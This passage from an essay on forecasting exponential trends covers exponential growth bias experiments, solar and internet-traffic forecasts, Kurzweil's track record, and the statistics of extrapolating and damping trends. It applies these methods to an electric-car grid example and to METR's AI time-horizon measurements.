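| 14 March | 11,685 | 732 |

The normal supply of free beds ran out around 1 March. Confirmed cases had been doubling every 2.5 days until then, and over the next six days they doubled every 3.3 days, so growth was slowing slightly as the beds ran out. Both figures are inexact because case counts depend on how many people get tested, but neither shows a turning point on 1 March, and a forecaster could not have found that date without knowing how many beds were free.

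Hospitals raised this threshold by converting wards and operating theatres. By 7 March they had prepared 482 beds for coronavirus patients, about five times the number normally free. At a doubling time of 3.3 days, a fivefold increase in beds delays reaching the threshold by about eight days. By 14 March the region had more coronavirus patients in intensive care than its total number of intensive-care beds before the epidemic.

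The number of patients in intensive care grew more slowly than the number of cases after 7 March, but this was not reassuring. Once the beds are full, the count is limited by the number of beds and no longer measures how many people need one.

### From benchmark to office

AI forecasts often assume that useful work grows in proportion to the time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. He estimated horizons for the same models at the stricter 80% success rate, using their scores on Epoch's index. Those estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

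The index implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

He blames the way people build benchmarks. A computer has to be able to mark the answers, so test designers choose clear-cut tasks, while real work is messy. Suppose every real task includes a messy step, such as finding out what a colleague wants, and the model gets that step right 75% of the time. It then can't reach 80% success on real tasks, however short, even if it never fails at anything else.

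A gap of this kind need not undermine the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon for real work also doubles every 4.2 months, it will reach each threshold about 21 months after the benchmark horizon does. A widening gap would be far more serious, and Naam says this one is widening. By his account, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted.

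Four months is a short period, and the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, since METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Critics have also told Naam that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published as much as OpenAI. His figures are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what these models can do at work today, but only weak evidence about how fast the gap is changing.

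### Whole jobs

Those who expect a sudden change can accept all of this and still say that people are looking for the effects too early. In Nordhaus's aviation example, going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, while going from one to none makes it infinite because the aircraft no longer needs a person. If a system does only 90% of a pilot's work, the airline still has to pay a pilot.

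The same could be true of AI research, where people set the pace until AI systems can run the whole cycle, from choosing experiments to checking results. So small effects today don't rule out large ones later.

They are equally compatible with small effects later, so this reply needs evidence of its own. If the reply is right, the human share of some complete jobs should be falling towards zero, even while total output barely moves. Longer horizons on tasks that AI could already do would not count as evidence. Nordhaus also mentions a race between automating old tasks and inventing new ones, so people may always have something left to do. He thinks machines would win that race if they became truly superintelligent, but calls this highly speculative.

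AI can cause harm sooner than it causes growth. Jones points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do a lot of harm. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if AI hasn't yet automated the rest of the economy.

Kurzweil's argument therefore works for quantities that can have their effect without much else changing. Lilies can cover a pond and a virus could fill Lombardy's hospital wards without any new invention. More computing power raises economic growth only if people find enough new uses for it, or if machines can also do the work that now holds growth back. If neither happens, the next doubling may add less to growth than the one before, even though it adds more computing power than any previous doubling.

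## How people and forecasters have misjudged exponential growth

Kurzweil defined the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. If people notice such trends late, they may perceive a sudden acceleration even though the percentage growth rate has stayed constant. Psychologists have studied this possibility since the 1970s. They call the underlying error exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity will become when it grows at a constant percentage rate.

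### Guessing the next number

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, showed people a pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before. They asked for an intuitive estimate of the index five years later. If growth continues at the same rate, the index reaches 22,026, but 90% of the participants answered less than half of that.

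Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe such answers with a formula. If a series grows at the continuous rate $b$ and its latest value is $y_0$, people's estimate for $n$ years later is roughly

$$\hat y = y_0\left(\alpha e^{\beta b}\right)^n.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and $\alpha$ is their general willingness to name large numbers, whatever the growth. Someone who extrapolated perfectly would have 1 for both. Most people had a $\beta$ of about 0.20 when they saw a table and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the pollution series $b$ is 1, so with $\alpha=1$ a reader of the table who was asked for the value five years ahead would answer $148\,e$, or about 403, which is the correct value for one year ahead. Adding the latest yearly increase five more times would have given 613.

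The psychologist Gregory Jones argued in *Perception of inflation* (1984) that people continue an exponential series with a polynomial, rather than by applying a shrunken growth rate. A polynomial, such as a quadratic, can bend upward while its percentage growth keeps slowing. An earlier version of his theory predicted that people who see more data will give higher estimates, because a polynomial drawn through more points of the same exponential rises faster.

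Seeing more data points can make people underestimate exponential growth more. Wagenaar and Timmers tested this in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. They gave 128 psychology students in Leiden three, five or seven points from the same stretch of a curve and 20 seconds to extend it. For the series that ran from 3 to 148, the correct answer was about 8,100. The fitted results imply typical answers of about 780 with three points, 440 with five and 320 with seven. Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth by the differences between neighboring numbers, which shrink when the points are closer together. If so, someone who checks a figure every day may underestimate its growth more than someone who checks once a month.

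Pictures don't remove the error either. In *The pond-and-duckweed problem* (1979), Wagenaar and Timmers replaced the numbers with duckweed spreading over a pond. People still underestimated the growth, and seeing more stages of it again made their estimates worse.

People did better when the series fell instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar asked 35 students in Utrecht about falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the correct answer five years later is 3. The typical student who predicted a value now took more than half of the growth rate into account, and the best quarter got the answers right. The largest changes in a falling series come first, so people see most of the total change before they have to predict, whereas in a rising series the largest changes are still to come.

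Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the seminal 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers cite it more and more. Its figures therefore deserve some caution. The general finding doesn't depend on it, because other researchers have found the same underestimation with different questions and much larger groups.

The bias may also cost people money. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used old American surveys that asked households how much they would repay in total on a \$1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. A total of \$1,200 implies a rate of about 35% a year, not 20%, because the borrower pays back part of the loan every month and on average owes only about half of it. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed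 for many other differences between them. But the question also tests whether people know how instalment loans work, and a correlation can't show that the error caused the borrowing.

### Coronavirus cases

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020 while coronavirus cases were growing exponentially. In the first, participants estimated the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7% on average. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so the curve they remembered was nearly straight. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

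In the second study, half of the participants first read, in three sentences, that many people wrongly imagine a steady daily increase and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upward more than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes a similar effect of short educational messages in Germany.

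In the third study, participants had to forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. All of them were told the current number and that it doubled every three days, but half also had to estimate four intermediate values, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of the other half. Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that working year by year made no difference. The results probably differ because Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had to work out the growth rate from the series and repeated the same mistake at every step, whereas Lammers and colleagues told participants the doubling time.

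How the growth rate is presented also matters. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants read about a country with 974 infected people. Some had to estimate, without a calculator, how many there would be after 30 days. One group was given the daily growth rate and the other the doubling time. *Intuition and exponential growth* gives results for similar questions, with 111 to 116 people in each row of results.

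| What participants read | Correct answer | Median answer | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Grows by 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

When growth was slow and participants were told the doubling time, their median answer was slightly too high. Even with the doubling time, their median answer for fast growth was only a quarter of the correct figure, as if they had counted eight doublings instead of ten. Participants did worst when estimating how many infections slowing the epidemic's growth from 26% a day to 9% would prevent. The correct answer was about 986,000 within the month, but the median answer was 8,600.

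People underestimate exponential growth less on log-scale charts, but they find it harder to read amounts off them. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves on 20 charts. They underestimated most on linear charts that showed a later stage of the epidemic, and less on log-scale charts. Exponential growth forms a straight line on a log scale, which probably explains the improvement. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extended straight trends precisely and with little bias. But in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020), 84% of people shown a linear chart correctly answered a basic question about the number of deaths, compared with 41%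 of those shown a log-scale chart.

### Why the bias can't date a knee

These experiments support Kurzweil's claim that people project growth in something close to a straight line. They don't show that people perceive a knee, because none asked participants to mark when growth seemed to turn. In the first coronavirus study, the curve participants remembered had almost no turn.

The bias also works the same way at every level. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, and someone always expects next year's increase to equal last year's. When the quantity reaches 4, they expect 6 and get 8. When it reaches 4 million, they expect 6 million and get 8 million. The error is always a quarter of the outcome, so in percentage terms this person is no more surprised in the twentieth year than in the second. The bias can therefore explain why growth keeps surprising people, but a threshold is needed to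 explain why one surprise feels like a turning point.

An experiment could test whether people see a knee because of how the chart is drawn or because of the amount itself. Participants would watch a quantity grow through many doublings and say when it took off. If they placed the turn near the right-hand edge of the chart whatever the level, it would be an effect of the drawing. If they placed it at the same level on every chart, they would be responding to the amount.

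### Solar power and expert panels

Specialists with data and plenty of time have made similar errors. In the International Energy Agency's main 2009 scenario, the world's solar capacity grew from about 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. Actual capacity passed that level in 2016. The scenario implied adding about 10 gigawatts a year, little more than the roughly 8 installed in 2009. For years, each new edition of the scenario started from a higher level but again kept yearly additions almost flat, while actual additions kept rising.

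The agency replied that its scenarios show what would happen under existing policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair defense of any single edition, since governments did introduce new subsidies. The defense is weaker for a decade of errors in the same direction, because by then new policies and cheaper panels had become part of the trend.

If the agency had simply extended the exponential, its forecast would have been too high. By the end of 2024, the world had about 1,860 gigawatts of solar capacity, 80 times as much as in 2009, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. The doubling time had lengthened from about 1.9 years between 2009 and 2016 to 3 years between 2016 and 2024. An analyst who had extended the earlier pace from 2016 would have predicted about 5,400 gigawatts for 2024, nearly three times the actual figure. The best forecast would have fallen between the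 extended exponential and the agency's scenarios, though much closer to the exponential on a log scale.

Solar's share of electricity will eventually limit its growth. The energy think tank Ember put that share at 8.8% worldwide in the first half of 2025, up from 6.9% a year earlier. It can double only about three and a half more times before it reaches 100%.

Forecasts of AI have often been too low as well. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that by 2025 an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its newer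 panel was substantially underestimating progress.

That is good evidence about tests, which AI companies work hard to pass, but weaker evidence about the experts' other predictions. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with office work shows how far test scores can exceed AI's usefulness at work, so a panel could greatly underestimate the scores and still be about right on the economy.

### Internet traffic and Kurzweil's predictions

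People who understand exponential growth can make the opposite mistake and overestimate it. In the late 1990s, telecommunications executives, especially at WorldCom, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in a 1998 report. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, and his colleague Kerry Coffman collected the figures they could find and concluded that traffic was roughly doubling every year.

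Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows almost 13-fold in a year and about 25,000-fold in four. Odlyzko (2003) estimated in *Internet traffic growth* that American backbone networks, the long-distance links between cities, carried about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 and between 20,000 and 35,000 four years later, an increase of at most about 23-fold. Telephone companies had meanwhile laid cable for demand that didn't arrive, and many went bankrupt.

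The claim had been true in 1995 and 1996. By Odlyzko's figures, traffic grew from 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, doubling every 112 days on average. The web was spreading, and commercial networks were replacing the old government one. The executives had mistaken the growth rate of two exceptional years for a permanent one. Modis made the opposite error in 2012, when he declared that the internet rush was over.

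Kurzweil's record is mixed, and he has graded it more favorably than outside volunteers have. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and fewer than half of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong repeated the exercise in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions from the same book. More than half of the ratings were plainly "false", and only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". The volunteers had to interpret some vague sentences, but that is unlikely to explain a result this poor.

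One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 tests the growth curve itself. He expected a \$1,000 computer to perform 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate at the time for the human brain. A leading graphics card of that period, Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, cost about that much and performed about 13 trillion ordinary operations per second, roughly 1,500 times fewer. His 2001 formula for the double exponential gives about 550 trillion for 2019, which is still 40 times too high. The card could run several times faster with the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use, but that would not close either gap. Computing kept getting cheaper at an exponential pace, but the pace did not accelerate as he had expected.

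Yet Kurzweil may have been too cautious about what machines would do. In the same book, he expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the machine for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil had a longer and harder test in mind, so this doesn't settle his prediction, but the result came four years before his date even though the hardware was behind his schedule.

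### The bias as an argument

Some writers use exponential growth bias to argue that a trend will continue. A 2026 article on AI in the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily begins with the legend of a king who promises an inventor one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard, with the amount doubling on each square after that. The king laughs at the request until his treasurers calculate the total. The article then extends METR's seven-month doubling time to 2035, when AI would complete 59 years of work by itself, and warns readers not to repeat the king's mistake.

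The forecast requires more than 17 further doublings from the newsletter's starting point of two and a half hours. That starting point was too low, since METR had measured about 12 hours in February. The article concedes that progress could slow, but the chessboard legend doesn't help a reader judge how likely that is, because the king agreed to 64 squares and so knew how many doublings to expect, while the number of doublings in AI progress isn't fixed in advance.

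The experiments have the same limitation. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process would go on "uninhibited", which made the exponential answer correct by definition. Someone who expects growth to slow may understand compound growth and disagree only about the growth rate.

In the third coronavirus study, a participant free of the bias would have multiplied the number of cases by 32, which is five doublings in 15 days. Confirmed American cases rose only about ninefold between 23 March and 7 April 2020, because the doubling time lengthened as people stayed at home. The correctly calculated answer would therefore have been more than three times the confirmed number.

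## How to forecast from an exponential trend

A forecaster who understands compound growth still has to estimate the growth rate and the level that matters, and say how wrong each estimate might be.

Imagine a region with 2 million cars, of which 2,000 are electric. The number of electric cars has doubled every year, on average, for eight years. The local electricity company wants to know when electric cars will overload its network on winter evenings. It could forecast this in seven steps.

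1. Name the outcome and the quantity that drives it. The outcome is an overloaded network, and the driver is the number of electric cars on the road. Yearly sales would be the wrong quantity because older cars need charging too.
2. Plot the quantity on a log scale and estimate the growth rate from several start dates. The company gets a doubling time of 12 months from all eight years, 9 months from the last three and 16 months from the last year alone.
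3. Test for a trend break instead of looking for a knee. The company asks whether these differences are larger than the usual scatter from year to year. They aren't, so it keeps all three estimates.
4. State the threshold in absolute units and explain why it lies there. The network has 200 megawatts to spare on a winter evening, and the average electric car draws 1 kilowatt at that hour, so the limit is 200,000 cars.
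5. Compute the crossing time as a range. The number of cars is at 1% of the threshold, or $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ doublings away. That takes 6.6 years at 12 months per doubling, 5.0 years at 9 months and 8.9 years at 16 months.
6. Weigh a ceiling and a slowdown. There are only 2 million cars to replace, and early buyers may be keener than later ones.
7. Say in advance what reading would change the forecast. Next year's count should be about 4,000. The company decides now that a count below 2,200 or above 7,200 would send it back to step 2.

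The fourth step often gets the least attention. If drivers set their cars to charge after midnight, the average evening draw per car might fall to a quarter of a kilowatt, and the limit would rise to 800,000 cars. The table shows how many years the trend would take to cross the threshold if the estimated threshold is right, four times too high or four times too low.

| Doubling time | True limit 50,000 cars | True limit 200,000 cars | True limit 800,000 cars |
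|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 12 months | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 16 months | 6.2 | 8.9 | 11.5 |

A fourfold error in the threshold is two doublings, so it moves the middle forecast by two years. Uncertainty about the doubling time moves it by about as much. The company could learn more about the threshold this winter by measuring when people charge their cars, but it would have to wait years for better evidence about growth.

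The ceiling matters less here. An S-curve reaches a threshold $M$ when its matching exponential reaches $M/(1-M/K)$, where $K$ is the ceiling, so it arrives late by

$$\text{delay} = T\log_2\frac{1}{1-M/K}.$$

With a ceiling of 2 million cars, the delay is about two months for a threshold of 200,000 and nine months for a threshold of 800,000. The delay is one doubling time when the threshold is half the ceiling, and 3.3 doubling times when it is 90% of the ceiling.

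### How large the error is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts tend to miss. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t.$$

Each year the logarithm changes by a usual amount, $\mu$, plus a random shock, $n_t$. The shocks don't cancel out later, so an unlucky year shifts the whole of the path that follows. The forecast therefore starts from the latest value, even when that value lies off the line through the older data:

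$$\hat y_{t+\tau} = y_t+\hat\mu\,\tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of years ahead and $\hat\mu$ is the average yearly change over the last $m$ years. Farmer and Lafond found that this method was more accurate on average than extending a fitted line, especially for forecasts a few years ahead.

The forecast goes wrong because new shocks accumulate and because $\hat\mu$ is only an estimate. If the shocks have standard deviation $K$ (a different $K$ from the ceiling), the expected squared error is

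$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from the new shocks and the second from the error in the estimated growth rate, which repeats every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record, and the second is larger at longer horizons. Farmer and Lafond add a correction for short records, which also give poor estimates of $K$.

Suppose the electric fleet's yearly growth typically differs from its average by 0.4 doublings. With eight years of data, the typical forecast error is then 0.42 doublings one year ahead. The company set its limits of 2,200 and 7,200 cars at twice that error, a factor of 1.8 in either direction. At 6.6 years ahead, the typical error is 1.4 doublings, which is 1.4 years of growth at one doubling a year.

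Next year's count would be about 3,400, 4,000 or 5,000 under the three doubling times, all well inside the limits. The company could learn from one more year of data that growth has stopped, but not which doubling time is right.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting past costs from earlier data. They started with 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five latest yearly changes. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted.

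Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlation between one year's shock and the next. Their best fit to the errors implies a correlation of 0.45, although the individual series suggested a weaker one. In the car example, this correlation raises the typical error from 1.4 years to about 1.8. It also makes a trend break harder to recognise, because two or three fast years in a row can occur without a lasting change in the growth rate.

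Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest history available for enough of the series. For forecasts ten years ahead, using 16 years of data instead of five cuts the typical error given by the formula by about a quarter. If growth rates had kept changing, old data would have been misleading, and longer histories would not have helped this much. So for technology costs, the estimate from the earliest start date deserves the most weight unless there is good evidence of a break in the trend.

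Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. At longer horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of their series were long enough to test this. The result favours plain extrapolation for about a decade, but it covers only the 53 technologies that had improved over the complete series. They left out 13 others, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have made that selection, and someone who extends a promising trend today can't know which group the technology will belong to.

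Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. The scatter $K$ rose by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement, so dividing the scatter by the improvement rate gives a similar uncertainty in years for fast and slow technologies. If electric cars were as erratic as a typical technology that improves by a factor of two a year, the typical error in the crossing date would be about 3.6 years, and the range of 5.0 to 8.9 years would be much too narrow.

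One forecast of solar panel prices shows how wide a realistic range can be. The price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and on that trend it would fall by more than 80% between 2013 and 2030. Yet the model gave a probability of roughly 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

More information about causes may not narrow the range of a forecast much. Costs often fall as an industry gains experience, so forecasters can predict them from cumulative production instead of from time alone. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that forecasts from production were only slightly better. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

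The evidence is also about costs, and Farmer and Lafond warned that production seems more likely to depart from exponential growth. Their own solar forecast supports this warning. They calculated that solar energy could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its exponential growth continued. That will be far too high, because solar supplied 8.8% of electricity in the first half of 2025, and electricity is only part of energy use. They contrasted their forecast with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels supply 16% of electricity in 2050. That is less than double the 2025 share and now looks far too low.

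### Should the forecaster damp the trend?

Business forecasters often assume that a trend will fade. Applied to a growth rate, this damping replaces the constant yearly change with one that shrinks by a factor $\phi$ each year:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = y_t+\hat\mu\left(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h\right).$$

If $\phi$ is 1, growth continues unchanged. If it is 0.9, each year's growth is nine-tenths of the previous year's, and all future growth adds up to $\phi/(1-\phi)$, or nine years' worth at today's pace. The electric cars are 6.6 doublings from the limit, so a small difference in $\phi$ determines whether they ever reach it.

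| $\phi$ | Doublings still to come | Years until 200,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 8.4 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 12.7 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | never |

The case for damping comes from large tests on business and economic data. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, compared a damped trend with a straight line (growth by a constant amount) on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition. One step ahead, the average errors were almost the same, at 8.3% for the damped trend and 8.7% for the straight line, but eighteen steps ahead they were 21.7% and 24.8%. The straight line often overshot, and an exponential trend rises even faster. They called the exponential version of their method "probably a dangerous option" when a computer applies it automatically.

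Later work also supports damping trends. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) describes the damped trend as very robust and hard to beat. *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* reports encouraging results from damping a growth rate instead of a fixed yearly amount. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) put "dampen trends/growth rates" at the top of their list, drawing on a contest with 100,000 time series. One of their methods halves each series' average growth rate, which in the car example would double the wait to 13 years.

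These results don't transfer directly to technology. Gardner and McKenzie's smaller sample of 111 series included 20 yearly ones, most with a strong trend. Their method damped only about a fifth of those, and was about as accurate on them as the straight line. The gains came from quarterly and monthly data, where trends were more erratic.

The amount of noise probably explains the difference. Castle and colleagues found they could imitate the yearly M4 data with average growth of 3% a year and typical shocks of 6%, twice the growth. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the typical shock to the cost of a transistor was about half the yearly improvement. It makes sense to shrink a growth rate that is hard to tell from noise. There is much less doubt that a trend like the transistor's is real, though it may still end.

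Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, warns that his method may forecast too low when a series trends strongly, and recommends estimating $\phi$ from the data. If a series consists of stretches with a steady trend, and each stretch can end suddenly, he interprets $\phi/(1-\phi)$ as the average time before the trend changes. McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, built a formal model on the same idea. A forecaster who sets $\phi$ at 0.9 therefore assumes that such trends last nine more years on average, and can compare that with how long similar trends have lasted.

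The growth trend in solar capacity needed damping. Extending its earlier pace from 2016 gives almost three times the actual 2024 capacity of 1,860 gigawatts. With $\phi=0.9$, the same calculation gives about 1,900, but a forecaster in 2016 could not have known to choose 0.9. A value of 0.95 gives 3,000, and 0.85 gives 1,300, so it would have been better to publish the range.

A reasonable compromise is to leave the trend in technology costs undamped for about a decade and to damp the trend in a product's adoption more, because adoption depends on buyers and has a ceiling. When the methods disagree, averaging their forecasts is usually safer than choosing one. Castle and colleagues averaged two simple forecasts and found that, in most kinds of series, the average was at least as good as the better of the two.

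### A working month for an AI system

METR's time horizon can go through the same steps. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. Take a working month, 167 hours, as the threshold. The distance is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} = 3.4\ \text{doublings}.$$

The table uses METR's fastest and slowest doubling times, from different starting years, and a middle value of four months.

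| Doubling time | Time to cross | Date, counting from spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | early 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 months | mid-2027 |
| 196 days | 22 months | early 2028 |

With the slowest doubling time, a forecast that started from GPT-5 instead gave July 2028. Starting from Mythos made the date about half a year earlier because Mythos was above the old trend line, and a forecast that starts from the latest value assumes that later models will stay above it too. If Mythos was above the line by chance and later models fall back to it, July 2028 is the better forecast.

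The calculation assumes that the true horizon was 16 hours, although METR gave that figure as a minimum. A true value of 24 hours would mean 0.6 fewer doublings. The calculation also uses a 50% success rate, and most employers would want a higher one. If success falls with task length as in the earlier example with $\beta=1$, the horizon for 80% success is a quarter as long. Reaching a working month at 80% success would then require two additional doublings, which would add 6 to 13 months to the forecast.

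A larger assumption is that tasks with clear answers are representative of real work. Naam compared them with work inside OpenAI and estimated a gap of about five doublings, which would add 15 to 32 months to the forecast even if the gap stopped widening. The table also leaves out any slowdown or further acceleration in the trend.

A month is a convenient threshold, but nobody has shown that some economic or scientific effect begins when AI can do a month's work rather than three weeks'. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it couldn't use its current tasks to confirm that a model had reached the threshold. Anyone who makes this forecast should first say which test would show whether it came true.

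Readers can also misread a forecast if they mistake its unit. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of that interval match their conversion formula only if a week has 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, the interval is 11 to 126 weeks, so a reader who took the published figures for working weeks would underestimate them by a factor of about four. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive because it ignores what is driving the trend.

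### When to act

Suppose the electricity company needs four years to strengthen its network. If the number of cars doubles every year, the company has to start when that number reaches a sixteenth of the limit, by the same arithmetic as for clearing the pond.

| Doubling time | Cars when work must start | Share of all cars | Years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 5,000 | 0.25% | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 12,500 | 0.6% | 2.6 |
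| 16 months | 25,000 | 1.25% | 4.9 |

In every row, electric cars are still rare when the company has to begin. Managers who wait until charging causes trouble will start several years too late.

AI policy faces the same difficulty. If a government needs two years to prepare for systems with a horizon of one working month, it should start when the horizon reaches 13 hours at the slowest doubling time, 2.6 hours at the middle one, or 34 minutes at the fastest. Mythos had passed all three horizons by spring 2026.

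But many trends stop, and preparing for them to continue costs money. Telephone companies in the late 1990s spent money on cables that went unused. Gardner found the same problem on a smaller scale when he worked on stocks of spare parts in the US Navy. When he tested a straight-line trend on a real inventory system, it consistently overestimated demand and would have required what he describes as ridiculous amounts of stock. The damped trend needed 7% less investment than the Navy's existing method, which ignored trends, and it saved \$30 million.

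He also cites Steven Schnaars, whose 1989 book *Megamistakes* reviewed thirty years of published forecasts for new products and technologies. Schnaars found that most were too high and that forecasts of accelerating growth had the largest errors. People tend to publish forecasts about products that excite them, so published forecasts may be worse than average. Forecasts don't always overshoot, however. Farmer and Lafond's results for costs were unbiased, and the energy agency's scenarios for solar power were too low.

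The company should strengthen the network when the probability of an overload is greater than $C/D$, where $C$ is the cost of the work and $D$ is the cost of an overload. If an overload would cost three times as much as the work, the threshold is one third. Suppose the company takes $\phi=0.9$ to mean that the trend has a 90% chance of surviving each year. Growth then has a 50% chance of lasting the full 6.6 years, which justifies building now. If the company waits 2.6 years and the trend is still intact, growth has a 66% chance of lasting the remaining four years, and building is still justified. If the yearly chance of survival were only 70%, the chance after waiting would be 24%, and the company should hold off.

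These probabilities are rough, because a trend that breaks may slow down without stopping, or may speed up. Waiting is also risky, because if the doubling time is nine months, the company would have to start within a year.

Dividing the work into stages reduces both risks. Suppose design and permits take the first two of the four years, and construction takes the other two and nearly all of the money. The company can start the design at 12,500 cars and put off the decision to build until there are 50,000. By then it has two more years of data. If growth has stopped, it has lost only what it spent on design and permits, and if growth has continued, it can still finish on time.
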